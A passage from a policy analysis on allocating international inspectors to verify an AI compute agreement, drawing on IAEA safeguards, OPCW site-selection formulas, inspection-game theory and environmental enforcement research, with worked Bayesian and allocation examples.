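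The secrecy of state-level approaches makes it harder to dispel such fears. A state sees only parts of its own plan, and Bytchkov and Cooley point out that nobody has independently assessed whether the plans are effective. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete plan would show a government which paths inspectors watch least. A state learns about visits and equipment at its own plants, but it can't tell from this whether a neighbour with similar plants got an easier plan. Several participants in the joint project suggested that the IAEA appoint a "safeguards auditor". An auditor with access to every plan could compare them without publishing any.

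Berdennikov's longest complaint was about information from third parties (other governments, organisations or private individuals). He feared that states would feed the IAEA false allegations, or use its inspectors to check what their own spies had told them. He wanted the IAEA to accept such information only if the source provided it officially and openly. The IAEA would also have to reveal the source and defend the information before the board.

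The IAEA replied that only a very small part of its information comes from third parties. Each year it receives around 700,000 entries in states' nuclear accounts, but only about 150 reports of nuclear trade enquiries that suppliers turned down. That proportion is not very reassuring, because one tip about a hidden building can matter more than thousands of routine entries. Better evidence is that the IAEA has rejected some tips as not credible. Mayhew recalls that it quickly concluded that information the United States used to justify invading Iraq was "not authentic". He adds that inspectors need a specific location they can visit before they can act on an allegation.

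Berdennikov's remedy would make false allegations easier to rebut. It would also expose sources, so intelligence agencies would probably share fewer reports, including true ones. The Russian and American experts accepted a compromise under which the IAEA may use outside information to plan its work but must base its conclusions on its own findings. This protects a state from being declared in breach because of a rumour. It is less help to a state that objects to extra inspection, because the plan includes the number of inspector-days, and a false tip could still bring an innocent state several weeks of additional visits.

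The last objection is that members can no longer check the IAEA's performance from its reports. As an example of what members used to get, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) cites the IAEA's report that in 2000 it met its goal for detecting missing amounts at 88% of the 276 plants with plutonium or other material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Bytchkov and Cooley found that by 2020 the annual report had too little detail for members to tell whether inspections were effective or the conclusions sound. They asked for state-by-state results and for performance targets that would show how much inspection each objective needs. Other participants wanted the IAEA to bring back the classified technical report it used to prepare alongside the annual one.

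The old figures were easy to check partly because they measured something narrow, and they did not cover secret programmes like Iraq's. The IAEA's newer targets for hidden activities should be more useful, but member states need to see the results. Otherwise they have to take it largely on trust that the evaluation groups are consistent and the factors are applied fairly.

### Political choices inside a formula

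Berdennikov described the old system as "by nature resistant" to political considerations. This fairly describes how inspectors applied it, since someone following a checklist has few opportunities to favour an ally. But the detection probabilities and deadlines written into the uniform criteria reflect how much risk governments were willing to tolerate, as well as technical considerations, and they weigh most heavily on countries that recycle plutonium. The criteria also did very little about undeclared sites, which benefited any state that had them.

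A formula for allocating AI inspectors would contain similar choices. Whether it counts the largest sites, computing performance or chips can change China's share of inspectors more than threefold. Once a treaty adopted one of these measures, the yearly allocation would look like arithmetic, and officials could answer any complaint by pointing to the formula. A choice that one side won in the negotiations might then go unquestioned for decades.

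Still, the parties would have agreed to the formula, and anyone can calculate whom it favours. Removing its bias may take a new negotiation, whereas the IAEA could correct a biased state-level plan within a year. But someone would have to notice the plan's bias first, and very few people could.

### Paragraph 82

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, gives states one way to complain about how the agency distributes its effort. Under paragraph 82, a state can ask for consultation if it considers that inspections are unduly concentrated on particular facilities. For example, if inspectors spent half their time at one of a state's ten similar fuel plants, the IAEA would have to discuss this at the state's request. It might have a good reason, such as unexplained losses at that plant, and the paragraph does not oblige it to reduce the visits. INFCIRC/153 also says that safeguards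 should avoid undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, but it does not specify how much interference is undue.

Paragraph 82 fits a system that plans inspections plant by plant. Japan could use it to object to the time inspectors spend at one reprocessing plant. The paragraph does not obviously cover a complaint that Japan as a whole gets a fifth of the world's inspector-days, or that a comparable country gets fewer.

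Under state-level judgment, comparisons between countries are the most likely to cause resentment. An AI agreement could let a state ask why it received more inspection than another state with similar compute. The inspectorate would sometimes struggle to answer without revealing its plans or sources. It could answer State B without revealing either, because B already knows about the 12,000 missing chips and the warehouse visits it postponed.

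## What a compliance record can and cannot show

An inspectorate might give three reasons for sending extra inspectors to State B because of its compliance record. The record may help predict whether the state will break the rules. Lighter inspection for states with good records may encourage compliance by rewarding it. And inspectors learn more from each visit when a state is open with them, so they need fewer visits. One reason can fail while another holds. For example, openness can save inspector-days even in a state that nobody trusts.

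### A clean record as evidence

Suppose inspectors start out thinking that there is a 10% chance that a state is hiding a violation. They inspect it five times and find nothing. How much this should reassure them depends on d, the chance that a single inspection would expose the violation if there were one. If the inspections are independent and never raise a false alarm, a violator passes all five with probability (1 − d)⁵, while an honest state always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the state is violating is now

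0.1 × (1 − d)⁵ / (0.1 × (1 − d)⁵ + 0.9).

If each inspection has a 50% chance of catching a violation, five clean inspections reduce the chance that the state is violating to about 0.3%. If each has only a 5% chance, perhaps because inspectors have to announce their visits and stay out of most of the building, five clean inspections reduce it only to about 7.9%. It would take 68 of the weaker inspections to provide as much reassurance as five of the stronger ones.

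Assuming that inspections are independent can also make a record look better than it is. Suppose the original 10% is split equally between the chance of a violation at a declared data centre and the chance of a hidden data centre that inspectors never visit. Five clean inspections of the declared site, each with a 50% chance of catching a violation there, bring the total down to about 5.4%. Further clean inspections of that site could not bring it below about 5.3%. Iraq had a clean record of this kind before 1991, and other countries have had one too. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, found that in four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity the IAEA appeared to be meeting its formal deadlines for detection.

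So an inspectorate has to know d to interpret a clean record, and for hidden sites it can usually only guess. Carlson (2018), in *Future Directions in IAEA Safeguards*, argues that the broader conclusion goes beyond what the IAEA directly knows. He suggests it would be sounder for the IAEA to report only that it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities. That would be more accurate, but a government reading it would still need to know how likely the IAEA was to find an indication if one existed.

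An inspectorate could also report more than a pass or a fail. *A Bayesian Approach to the Evaluation of Nuclear Material Safeguards Activities* (Dixon, 1982) proposes using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each amount of material that might be missing. An AI inspectorate might report a 95% chance that fewer than 200 chips are missing from a site, which is more useful than reporting that the site passed. It would first have to study its own tests to learn how likely each result is for each number of missing chips.

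Bad marks on a record should be weighed the same way. Suppose 60% of violators would have a gap like State B's 12,000 missing chips. If 30% of honest states have one too, the gap raises the chance of a violation from 10% to only 18%. If only 2% do, the chance rises to 77%. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, inspectors have to examine the import records of states that nobody suspects, which is a good reason to keep inspecting trusted states even if none of them is violating.

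### What it takes to deter a state

Inspectors want to discourage violations as well as find them. In the simplest inspection game, a state gets nothing extra if it complies. If it violates, it gains G if inspectors miss the violation and loses L if they detect it. When the probability of detection is p, a violation is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + L), so that is the lowest probability of detection that will deter the state.

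If G is 1 and L is 4, a 20% chance of detection is enough. If G rises to 4 and L stays the same, the required chance is 50%. If each inspector-day has an independent 5% chance of exposing the violation, the first case needs 5 inspector-days and the second needs 14.

Capacity matters in this game because a state with more chips can train a more powerful forbidden model, which raises its gain, G. In the example, however, a gain four times as large requires less than three times as many inspector-days, which gives some support to a formula in which inspector-days rise more slowly than compute. The parties could also raise the penalty, since with G at 4 and L at 16 a 20% chance of detection is again enough.

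The state's past does not appear in the condition, so its record is relevant to deterrence only if it reveals something about G or L. Five years of punctual reports reveal little about either. But if a government shut down a profitable laboratory after finding that it had broken the rules, that suggests it values forbidden AI less than others do or fears the penalty more. If past sanctions had little effect on it, its L is probably small.

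L also depends on other governments. Carlson stresses that inspections deter violations only if governments are ready to act on what inspectors find. If they impose the penalty in only half of all cases, an L of 4 is in effect an L of 2, and deterring a state with a G of 1 takes a 33% chance of detection instead of 20%. By this reasoning, a state with a powerful protector should get more inspection even if its record is spotless, although an inspectorate would be unlikely to give that as its reason.

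A clean record may show only that inspection deterred a state, not that the state has little wish to cheat. Suppose inspectors would have caught a violation 60% of the time. Every state that needs less than 60% to deter it would have complied, including the one with G and L both equal to 4. If the inspectorate rewards that state by cutting the chance of detection to 30%, the expected value of a violation rises to 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, and we should expect the state to cheat. Compliance under light inspection would be better evidence of a state's inclinations, but light inspection is also more likely to miss a violation. The most informative record would come from a period when a state believed it could cheat unnoticed and later evidence showed that it had not cheated.

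The theory of inspection games grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), extends the simple version to games in which an inspector has to spread a limited number of visits over time. It also shows the value of "leadership", where the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

A small example shows why commitment helps. Suppose a visit always exposes a violation, and the inspectorate loses 1 for each visit and 10 for each violation it misses. For the state, G is 1 and L is 4. If the inspectorate decides afresh each month, it has no reason to visit when it is sure the state is complying, but if it never visits, the state will cheat. In equilibrium, the inspectorate visits in 20% of months and the state cheats in 10%. If the inspectorate instead commits to visiting in slightly more than 20% of months, chosen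 at random, the state does best never to cheat, and the inspectorate makes almost the same number of visits.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time* that an inspectorate can credibly announce its strategy, whereas a state that plans to cheat cannot. In their models the number of visits is fixed, so the inspectorate is not tempted to save money by skipping one, and commitment matters mainly when false alarms are possible. Without commitment, an inspectorate convinced of a state's honesty would be inclined to dismiss every alarm as false. This is an argument for a published formula, since commitment is harder for an inspectorate that revises its opinion of each state every year.

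Avenhaus and Krieger also found that in many of these games the inspectorate can decide when to visit without knowing a state's gains and losses, which analysts can usually estimate only roughly. Suppose inspectors make a full inspection at the end of the year and have one surprise visit to use at the end of March, June or September. The best plan is to choose March with probability 1/3, June with probability 1/2 and September with probability 1/6. Whenever a violation starts, inspectors will then find it within at most five and a half months on average. The state complies if the penalty outweighs the gain from that much cheating and cheats otherwise, but the plan is the best one available in either case. With a better estimate of the state's motives, analysts might conclude that one surprise visit is too few, but they would not change the plan for that visit.

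### Lighter inspection as a reward

Even if a good record says little about a state's motives, the prospect of lighter inspection might encourage it to comply. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, used this idea to explain why American firms mostly followed environmental rules although inspections were rare and fines were small. His model works as follows:

1. The regulator divides firms into a good group and a bad group. It inspects the bad group more often and fines it more heavily.
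2. If inspectors catch a firm in the good group breaking the rules, the regulator moves it to the bad group.
3. If inspectors find a firm in the bad group complying, the regulator moves it back to the good group with some fixed probability.
4. Each firm knows these rules and chooses when to comply so as to keep its long-run costs as low as possible.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model with 114 students. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars a period. Firms in the good group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the bad group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. A firm in the bad group that was inspected and found compliant had a 90% chance of returning to the good group. The expected fine in the bad group was 150, less than the cost of complying,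 so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. The model predicts that firms in the bad group will comply anyway to get back to the good group, where the expected fine for violating is lower.

Oddly, firms violate while they are in the good group and comply while they are in the bad one. With these numbers, a firm spends 69% of its time in the good group and 31% in the bad group. This still produces more compliance than treating all firms alike. Spreading the same number of inspections evenly would give each firm a 29% chance of inspection per period. Even if every firm faced a fine of 300, the expected fine would be about 88, so no firm with a compliance cost of 200 would comply.

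The students behaved roughly as predicted. They violated in 89% of their choices in the good group and 37% in the bad group. When Cason and Gangadharan cut the chance of returning to the good group from 90% to 10%, violations in the bad group rose to 81%. A state placed in a bad group therefore has little reason to behave better unless it has a realistic chance of returning to the good group.

Field studies also suggest that basing inspections on compliance records can be effective. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American paper mills in which regulators inspected violators more often for three to six months after catching them, and one of Canadian fuel storage sites in which inspections slightly reduced later violations. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) gives the largest estimate, based on more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial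 plants under the US Clean Air Act. Under that law, regulators can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections and higher fines until it has resolved all its violations. Blundell and colleagues estimated that without this escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same.

That figure comes from simulating a different policy with a model fitted to the data, since regulators never abolished the system. It also covers both fines and inspections. An AI inspectorate probably could not fine a state, so its deterrent would be much weaker.

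*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows a more serious problem with using the model in an AI agreement. Sorting firms by record has no advantage if the regulator wants everyone to comply all the time. To make firms in the good group comply, the expected penalty there must already exceed the cost of complying, and a firm that always complies has no reason to fear the bad group. Harrington's scheme saves inspections only because the regulator accepts some violations. That is tolerable for air pollution, where each plant that complies makes the air a little cleaner, but in an AI agreement a single forbidden training run might be what the parties signed the agreement to prevent.

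Friesen also found that a regulator content with partial compliance can do better than Harrington's scheme by moving firms into the bad group at random and using their records only to decide when to let them out. Firms in the good group will cheat anyway, so inspecting them is a waste.

Other results further weaken the case for rewards. Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's conclusions need not hold if firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. Both conditions certainly apply to states. *Regulatory dealing* explains the same American evidence differently, suggesting that regulators tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that it is unclear whether a regulator short of resources should even treat a frequent violator's next violation more harshly than an occasional violator's. A firm may offend often because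 penalties have little effect on it, in which case the regulator might prevent more violations by threatening other firms.

Mistakes by inspectors limit how severe a scheme can be. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a variant with a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. In theory this greatly reduces violations, but if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse firms that comply, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. A state with a 5% chance each year of being wrongly found in violation has a 64% chance of this happening at least once in twenty years, so an AI agreement should let findings of noncompliance expire.

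### Building a record in order to exploit it

A state that expects lighter inspection in return for good behaviour could behave well until inspections are reduced and then cheat. Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, analysed a similar problem in which a donor decides whether to keep sending aid to a country and can learn how the country uses it only through costly inspections. When trust is high, the donor pays without inspecting and the recipient stops making an effort. Trust then gradually declines until the donor starts inspecting at random. When trust is low, either the relationship collapses or the recipient works hard to restore trust, after which the cycle can start again. They cite aid to Pakistan and Kenya as examples of such cycles.

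This can happen without a long-term plot, because the recipient takes advantage of trust whenever it has it. A government that was sincere when it signed an AI agreement could drift in the same way. The result depends on the donor being unable to commit itself. If it could, and the relationship was worth having, the donor would do best to inspect at a fixed rate forever, and the recipient would always make an effort. An inspectorate that lets a good record reduce inspection without limit can therefore lose most of the benefit of inspecting. It can prevent this by fixing a minimum level of inspection in advance.

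However, more inspection is not always better in this model. If inspections become cheap, the donor may inspect so much that the recipient no longer finds the relationship worth the effort. A state can likewise leave a treaty if it finds the inspections too burdensome.

### Trust and transparency

Trust and transparency both justify fewer inspections, but for different reasons. Trust is an opinion about what a state will do, while transparency concerns what inspectors can see. People easily confuse the two because friendly governments are often open.

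In the earlier example of States X and Y, inspectors needed fewer visits to the open state for the same chance of detection. This would be true even if everyone thought that state's government was dishonest, because inspectors see more on each visit there and can deter cheating equally well with fewer visits.

A loss of transparency is also easier to notice than misplaced trust. Inspectors find out that a state has stopped being transparent when it refuses them entry, whereas they may discover that they were wrong to trust it only after it has trained the forbidden model. An inspectorate that has reduced its visits because of good access can restore them as soon as access gets worse, as long as it still has inspectors to send and the state lets them in.

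A state's openness to inspection should reduce verification effort only for violations that the openness would expose. A state might let inspectors go anywhere in its declared data centres, at any hour, because its forbidden training run is somewhere else. Good access to the declared sites is a reason to visit them less often, but not to spend less time looking for hidden ones.

A lack of transparency is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. Carlson observes that refusing to cooperate strengthens suspicion, but that some states with nothing to hide may hold back because they think Western powers have too much influence over the IAEA. The inspectorate can avoid arguing about motives by treating poor access mainly as a limit on what each visit can reveal, which justifies more visits without accusing the state of anything.

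States can also be transparent with one another. Carlson contrasts the IAEA's confidentiality with two other systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its parties much of what other states declare and summaries of inspection data, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives them all the data from its monitoring stations. If the parties to an AI agreement shared information like this, each could judge for itself how much a clean record was worth. They would probably share less about data centres, because the details have commercial value.

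If chips kept logs that their operators could not alter, inspectors could check past computing as well as present computing, and a state could not escape by cheating briefly and then behaving well. In a tax experiment by Cason and Gangadharan, people complied more when an auditor who caught them went back over earlier years than when the auditor only watched them in later ones. Pollution regulators can seldom check earlier years, because they cannot measure past emissions.

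### What changes for AI

When an AI agreement takes effect, no state will have a compliance record under it. Earlier conduct is a poor substitute, because training a very large model before the agreement existed did not violate it. State-level judgment would have to start from capability, transparency and the parties' existing views of each other.

Governments will probably disagree about whether a state is cheating, even when they see the same compliance record. Suppose one government puts the chance at 40%, while an ally of that state puts it at 5%. After five clean inspections that would each catch a violation half the time, their estimates fall to 2% and 0.2%, so they have little left to disagree about. If each inspection would catch a violation only 5% of the time, their estimates after five clean inspections are still 34% and 4%. Thorough inspection in the early years would therefore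 also create a record that both sides could use.

Inspectors can catch a violation without a long record. In North Korea, as Carlson recounts, they had barely begun work when they found that the country's declaration was incomplete. The key step was checking that first declaration against physical evidence. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare each state's first register of chips with manufacturers' sales records.

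A second difference is that the gain from cheating might suddenly increase. A new algorithm could turn a cluster that was useful for one forbidden purpose into one that offers a decisive military advantage. If G rises from 1 to 36 while L stays at 4, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from 20% to 90%. Ten years of compliance at the old value of G would be almost no evidence of how the state would behave at the new one. L might fall at the same time. Carlson describes a dash for nuclear weapons as a race to finish before anyone notices, and other governments may be unable to punish a state that has won such a race.

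Governments also change, so a compliance record goes out of date. In the earlier example, the chance that the state was violating fell to about 0.3% after five good inspections. Suppose that in each following year there is a 3% chance that a new government, or the old one after changing its mind, starts a violation. If inspections stop, the chance that the state is violating rises above the original 10% within four years and reaches 14% after five. If inspectors make one equally good inspection every year and keep finding nothing, the chance settles at about 3% and does not return to 0.3%.

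Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, studied what an inspector should do when conditions change. Past data can be very useful. In New York City, they note, inspectors looking for illegally divided homes had found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of cases. After analysts combined the city's databases to predict where to look, the figure rose above 70%. Yet in their model, an inspector who always follows what past data currently suggests does no better in the long run than one who ignores it. This inspector stops watching whoever looks safe, gets no new data about them, and doesn't notice when things get worse. The best policy also takes into account what the inspector would learn from each inspection, and never completely stops monitoring.

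In the same model, this policy loses its advantage if the people under inspection can see the inspector's data. This is a concern for an AI agreement because a state knows much of its own inspection history. But the model assumes a large population of potential violators who each think only about the present, whereas a government can plan around inspections for years.

Finally, the record may belong to a company rather than to the host state. Suppose a company with data centres in three countries hides a forbidden run in one of them. The host government knew nothing about it and helps the inspectors when asked. The violation is stronger evidence about the company's other data centres, including those abroad, than about its competitors in the host country. If the inspectorate adds it to the host's record, it will send extra inspectors to the competitors and none to the company's foreign sites.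 The reward scheme also fails, because the company that decides whether to cheat does not bear most of the extra inspection. American regulators avoid this under the Clean Air Act by attaching high-priority status to the individual plant.

However, a company's record is easier to escape than a state's, because the owners can sell the data centre, close the company and hire the same engineers under a new name. An inspectorate would need to keep records for both companies and states, and to enter in a state's record mainly what its government did. State B's government postponed the warehouse visits, so the postponements belong in the state's record. The 12,000 missing chips may belong in the importing company's record, unless the government is hiding them.

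## Combining a compute baseline with judgment of states

The parties to an AI agreement could use a formula to set roughly how much inspection each state gets, and let the inspectorate use its judgment to adjust the result within limits. They would then have to agree on whether the inspectorate may raise a state's allocation, lower it, or both, and by how many inspector-days.

### Four mixed rules

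A formula sets the most inspection a state can receive, and the inspectorate chooses an amount below that ceiling, as the IAEA does under INFCIRC/153. This protects states from excessive inspection, but inspectors can do little about a state that needs more than its ceiling. The ceilings also have to add up to more than the inspectorate's budget. Otherwise, inspectors couldn't use days saved in one state elsewhere, because every other state would already be at its limit.

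A formula floor allocates only part of the budget by formula, say 70%, and lets the inspectorate allocate the rest as it sees fit. No state can persuade the inspectorate to exempt it from inspection entirely, but a state that the inspectorate distrusts could receive all of the remaining 30%.

A bounded multiplier limits judgment in both directions. The inspectorate multiplies each state's weight in the formula by a number m, which is below 1 if the state is unusually open and above 1 if there are unresolved questions about it:

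E = B × m × f(C) / (the sum of m × f(C) over all states)

The treaty keeps m between fixed limits, such as 0.6 and 1.5.

The parties could also combine a formula with automatic triggers. The inspectorate would hold back a reserve of inspector-days and use it for extra visits after certain events, such as a gap in a chip register, so nobody would have to decide whether the state is trustworthy. But the triggers would cover only events the parties had anticipated.

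### How chemical inspectors choose plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has for years applied a formula with several factors to "other chemical production facilities". These are ordinary plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on the treaty's control lists. OPCW (2025) counted 4,441 of these sites open to inspection in 80 countries at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 137 of them that year, or about 3%, and spent roughly eight inspector-days on each.

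The convention's text, which the OPCW publishes, requires a random choice of sites, weighted by equitable geographical spread, what the staff know about each site and its activities, and proposals by member states. It also limits how many inspections a state can get in a year, including inspections of some related plants, to three plus 5% of the state's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 340 sites therefore has the same limit as one with 1,000.

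When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country and then a plant within it, so a country with one plant was as likely to be drawn as a country with hundreds. Since 2008, the draw has taken into account the number of plants and their relevance to the convention. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) outlines the history.

Under the formula in OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011), a state with n sites in the draw has a geographical weight of 1 + √n/2, so a state with four sites has a weight of 2 and a state with 400 has a weight of 11. A second weight, which counts equally, replaces n with the total of the sites' relevance scores. A site's relevance score rises with the number of plants on it, is seven times higher if any plant there makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and is lower if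 inspectors came recently. The staff also sort each state's uninspected sites into thirds by relevance and take 85% of their first-time inspections from the top third.

This formula does not depend on how a state has behaved. Only proposals by member states could have brought governments' suspicions into the draw, and they have never been part of it. The convention required its members to decide by their third year how to count proposals. In 2011 the OPCW was still leaving them out because members had not agreed, and in 2023 it still called the method interim. Negotiators who want state-level judgment in an AI agreement should probably settle the details before they sign, because governments may never agree on them afterwards.

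OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows how the components interfere with one another. In the full inspection plan for 2022, highly relevant sites were 22% of all sites and received 40% of the inspections, as intended. But within the top third, sites with low scores made up 14% of the pool and received 25% of the inspections. This is probably because the thirds are relative to each state, so a country with only a few harmless plants still has a top third, and because the geographical weight favours small countries.

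The limit on inspections per state also distorted the results. The number of sites the draw selected in each state correlated at 0.98 with the state's total number of sites. After the OPCW moved inspections away from states that had reached their limit, the correlation fell to 0.89. A similar limit in an AI agreement would mostly benefit the United States and China.

### Automatic triggers

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University proposed automatic triggers that would respond to anomalies in a global monitoring network. The network would cover power grids, chip exports, cloud use and data that operators volunteer. No government would have to accuse another, which governments seldom do. The OPCW, for example, received no request for a challenge inspection in 2024.

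Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers for later work, but the scheme depends heavily on it. Suppose the network checks 500 sites every month and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. That is 60 false alarms a year, and if each takes 12 inspector-days, the total is 720 inspector-days. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the total would be 3,600.

Some obvious triggers for inspection would go off constantly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report their imports and exports of certain chemicals, and the OPCW compares the importer's records with the exporter's. Of the 807 transfers in 2023 that were large enough to require a declaration, 567 showed a discrepancy. The discrepancies involved 89 countries, and probably few of them were making chemical weapons. If records of chip shipments disagreed as often, a missing shipment like State B's would be very weak evidence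 of a violation, and a rule that sent inspectors after every mismatch would quickly use up the reserve.

States with the most sites would also produce the most false alarms, so triggers would partly reproduce a capacity-based allocation. A state that planned to cheat could set off false alarms to keep inspectors busy. The inspectorate could guard against this by ranking alarms by the number of chips involved and choosing at random among the small ones.

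### The six factors for AI

The other mixed rules need a way to judge a state. The IAEA's six state-specific factors are a reasonable starting point, and most have a close equivalent for AI.

| IAEA factor | Equivalent for AI | How objectively can inspectors score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force and conclusion drawn | Whether the state accepts optional extra access, and whether inspectors have concluded that it has no hidden clusters | The first is a yes or no; the second is a judgment |
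| Nuclear industry and technical capabilities | Chips, power supply, chip factories, fast networking, skilled researchers | Hardware is countable; skill and secret algorithms are not |
| State's accounting system | A national chip register, a regulator and independent audits | Inspectors can compare the register with their own counts |
| Ability to use certain measures | Unannounced visits, cameras, devices that record network traffic | Mostly yes or no for each site |
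| Cooperation | Late registers, delayed visas, refused visits, slow answers | Dates and refusals are countable; their importance is a judgment |
| Experience in the state | Unexplained chip gaps, power cuts, local fighting | Inspectors can count the problems but have to judge how serious they are |

The multiplier should not include capability, because C already measures most of it. Otherwise, a state with many chips would get extra inspection twice for the same reason.

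The fourth factor is the easiest to score. The IAEA calls it objective because inspectors either can or cannot use a given measure in a state. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a good candidate measure for AI. Operators would fit existing data centres with taps that record network traffic. Each side would then re-run some of the work on computers it trusts, and the two sides would compare results. Inspectors can easily check whether a site has working taps.

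Cooperation is harder to quantify. In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Cooley and Moran tried to find numerical measures for the IAEA's factors and concluded that no factor can be meaningfully quantified as a whole, although parts of some can. They suggest four grades for each part of cooperation, from a practice worth recommending to other states down to one that makes inspections less effective. A practice that only makes inspections less efficient gets a less severe grade. This distinction between effectiveness and efficiency would be useful for AI verification. An inspectorate can make up for a state taking three weeks to issue visas by adding staff or planning earlier, but it cannot make up for being kept out of one hall of a data centre by spending more days in the others.

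Cooley and Moran also advise against adding up each state's grades into one score. The parts are not equally important, the right weights would depend on each state's industry, and governments would fight over them. Inspectors could not tell from a single score what to do differently, and the state could not tell what to improve. This is a serious objection to a multiplier, because m is a single score.

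The treaty could answer much of the objection by calculating m from separate, published factors. For example, a state might get a factor of 0.8 for accepting unannounced visits and 0.75 for installing network taps, which multiply to 0.6. A government could then see exactly how much each concession would lower m. Negotiators would still have to choose the factors, partly on political grounds, but they would do so in public and before they knew which states would benefit most.

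### National laws as evidence

The third factor, a state's own controls, is becoming more relevant as some governments start to regulate AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties that take effect there in January 2027. An Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

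These laws would justify only a small reduction in inspection. They concern companies' safety practices, so they might help inspectors check that a model passed a required test, but a safety framework does not show how many chips are in a building. An inspectorate that reduced inspection because a country had such laws would also favour countries that regulate through published statutes, whether or not anyone enforced them. It would do better to compare the audits with its own findings for a few years and reduce inspection only where the two agreed.

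International inspectors can rely only so far on even good national audits. Cooley and Moran point out that a national nuclear authority is usually part of the government, so the IAEA has to assume that it would help hide a diversion. The IAEA has saved money by carrying out joint inspections and sharing equipment with Euratom, but it has not found a way to rely on a national authority's records without making its own checks less effective. Private auditors in Illinois would be harder for the US government to control than a federal agency, though probably not impossible.

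### Where the information would come from

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to evaluate states. For each, Krawec asked how technically difficult an AI version would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. In three worked examples, Krawec rated a database of public information about AI as highly feasible, voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, and compulsory inventories of data centre hardware as having low feasibility.

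The inventories rate low because they require an international body with the power to demand them. An agreement that provides for inspectors would create such a body and largely remove this obstacle. Removing it is necessary because every rule that starts from installed compute depends on inventories.

The database, by contrast, is useful because researchers could build it before any agreement exists. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country, and analysts then confirm or discard each item. Inspectors could compare a similar collection for AI with each state's first register of chips. But a country with a free press will generate more stories about suspicious data centres than a country where reporters risk prison. The inspectorate should therefore use the database to decide which places to visit,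 and keep the number of bad stories out of m.

Voluntary reports can come more often than compulsory ones. Under the IAEA's scheme, a state can send trade data every month or quarter even if its agreement requires a report only once a year. For AI, Krawec suggests that developers volunteer incident reports and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. But developers can choose what to volunteer, so these reports deserve less credit than a tap or an unannounced visit.

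### An example with five states

Suppose an inspectorate has 10,000 inspector-days a year for five hypothetical states with a total of 12 million H100-equivalents. The table shows each state's inspector-days under a proportional formula, a square-root formula, and a square-root formula with a bounded multiplier.

| State | Compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Proportional | Square root | Square root with judgment |
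|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 8 | 6,667 | 4,550 | 4,526 |
| State 2 | 3 | 2,500 | 2,786 | 2,771 |
| State 3 | 0.5 | 417 | 1,138 | 679 |
| State 4 | 0.4 | 333 | 1,017 | 1,518 |
| State 5 | 0.1 | 83 | 509 | 506 |

In the last column, State 3 has an m of 0.6 because it is very open, and State 4 has an m of 1.5 because it has not answered questions about missing chips. The other three states have an m of 1. State 4 gains 501 days, 459 of which come from State 3. The two largest states each lose about 0.5% of their days.

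They lose so little partly because the two adjustments nearly cancel out. Without State 3's reduction, State 4's extra days would come from all the other states, and State 1 would lose 220 days. Judgments about the largest states would have much bigger effects. An m of 1.5 for State 1 alone would give it 1,010 more days, an increase of only 22% because State 1's own weight is such a large part of the total. The same m for State 4 alone would add 435 days, or 43%.

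The two largest states would probably insist on an m of 1 for themselves, since neither would want officials to grade it against its main rival. Judgment would then change the number of days most in middle-sized states. State 5 has so little compute that even an m of 1.5 would add only 235 days.

The choice of formula affects the allocation more than the judgment of states does. Switching from the proportional formula to the square-root formula takes 2,117 days away from State 1, more than four times as many as the two multipliers move.

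The best justification for an m of 0.6 is that each visit to an open state reveals more. Suppose a visit to an ordinary state has a 10% chance of exposing a violation. If State 3's openness raises that chance to about 16%, it can have 40% fewer visits with no loss of detection. Inspectors could estimate these chances by hiding test discrepancies in the records of volunteer sites and seeing how often visiting teams find them.

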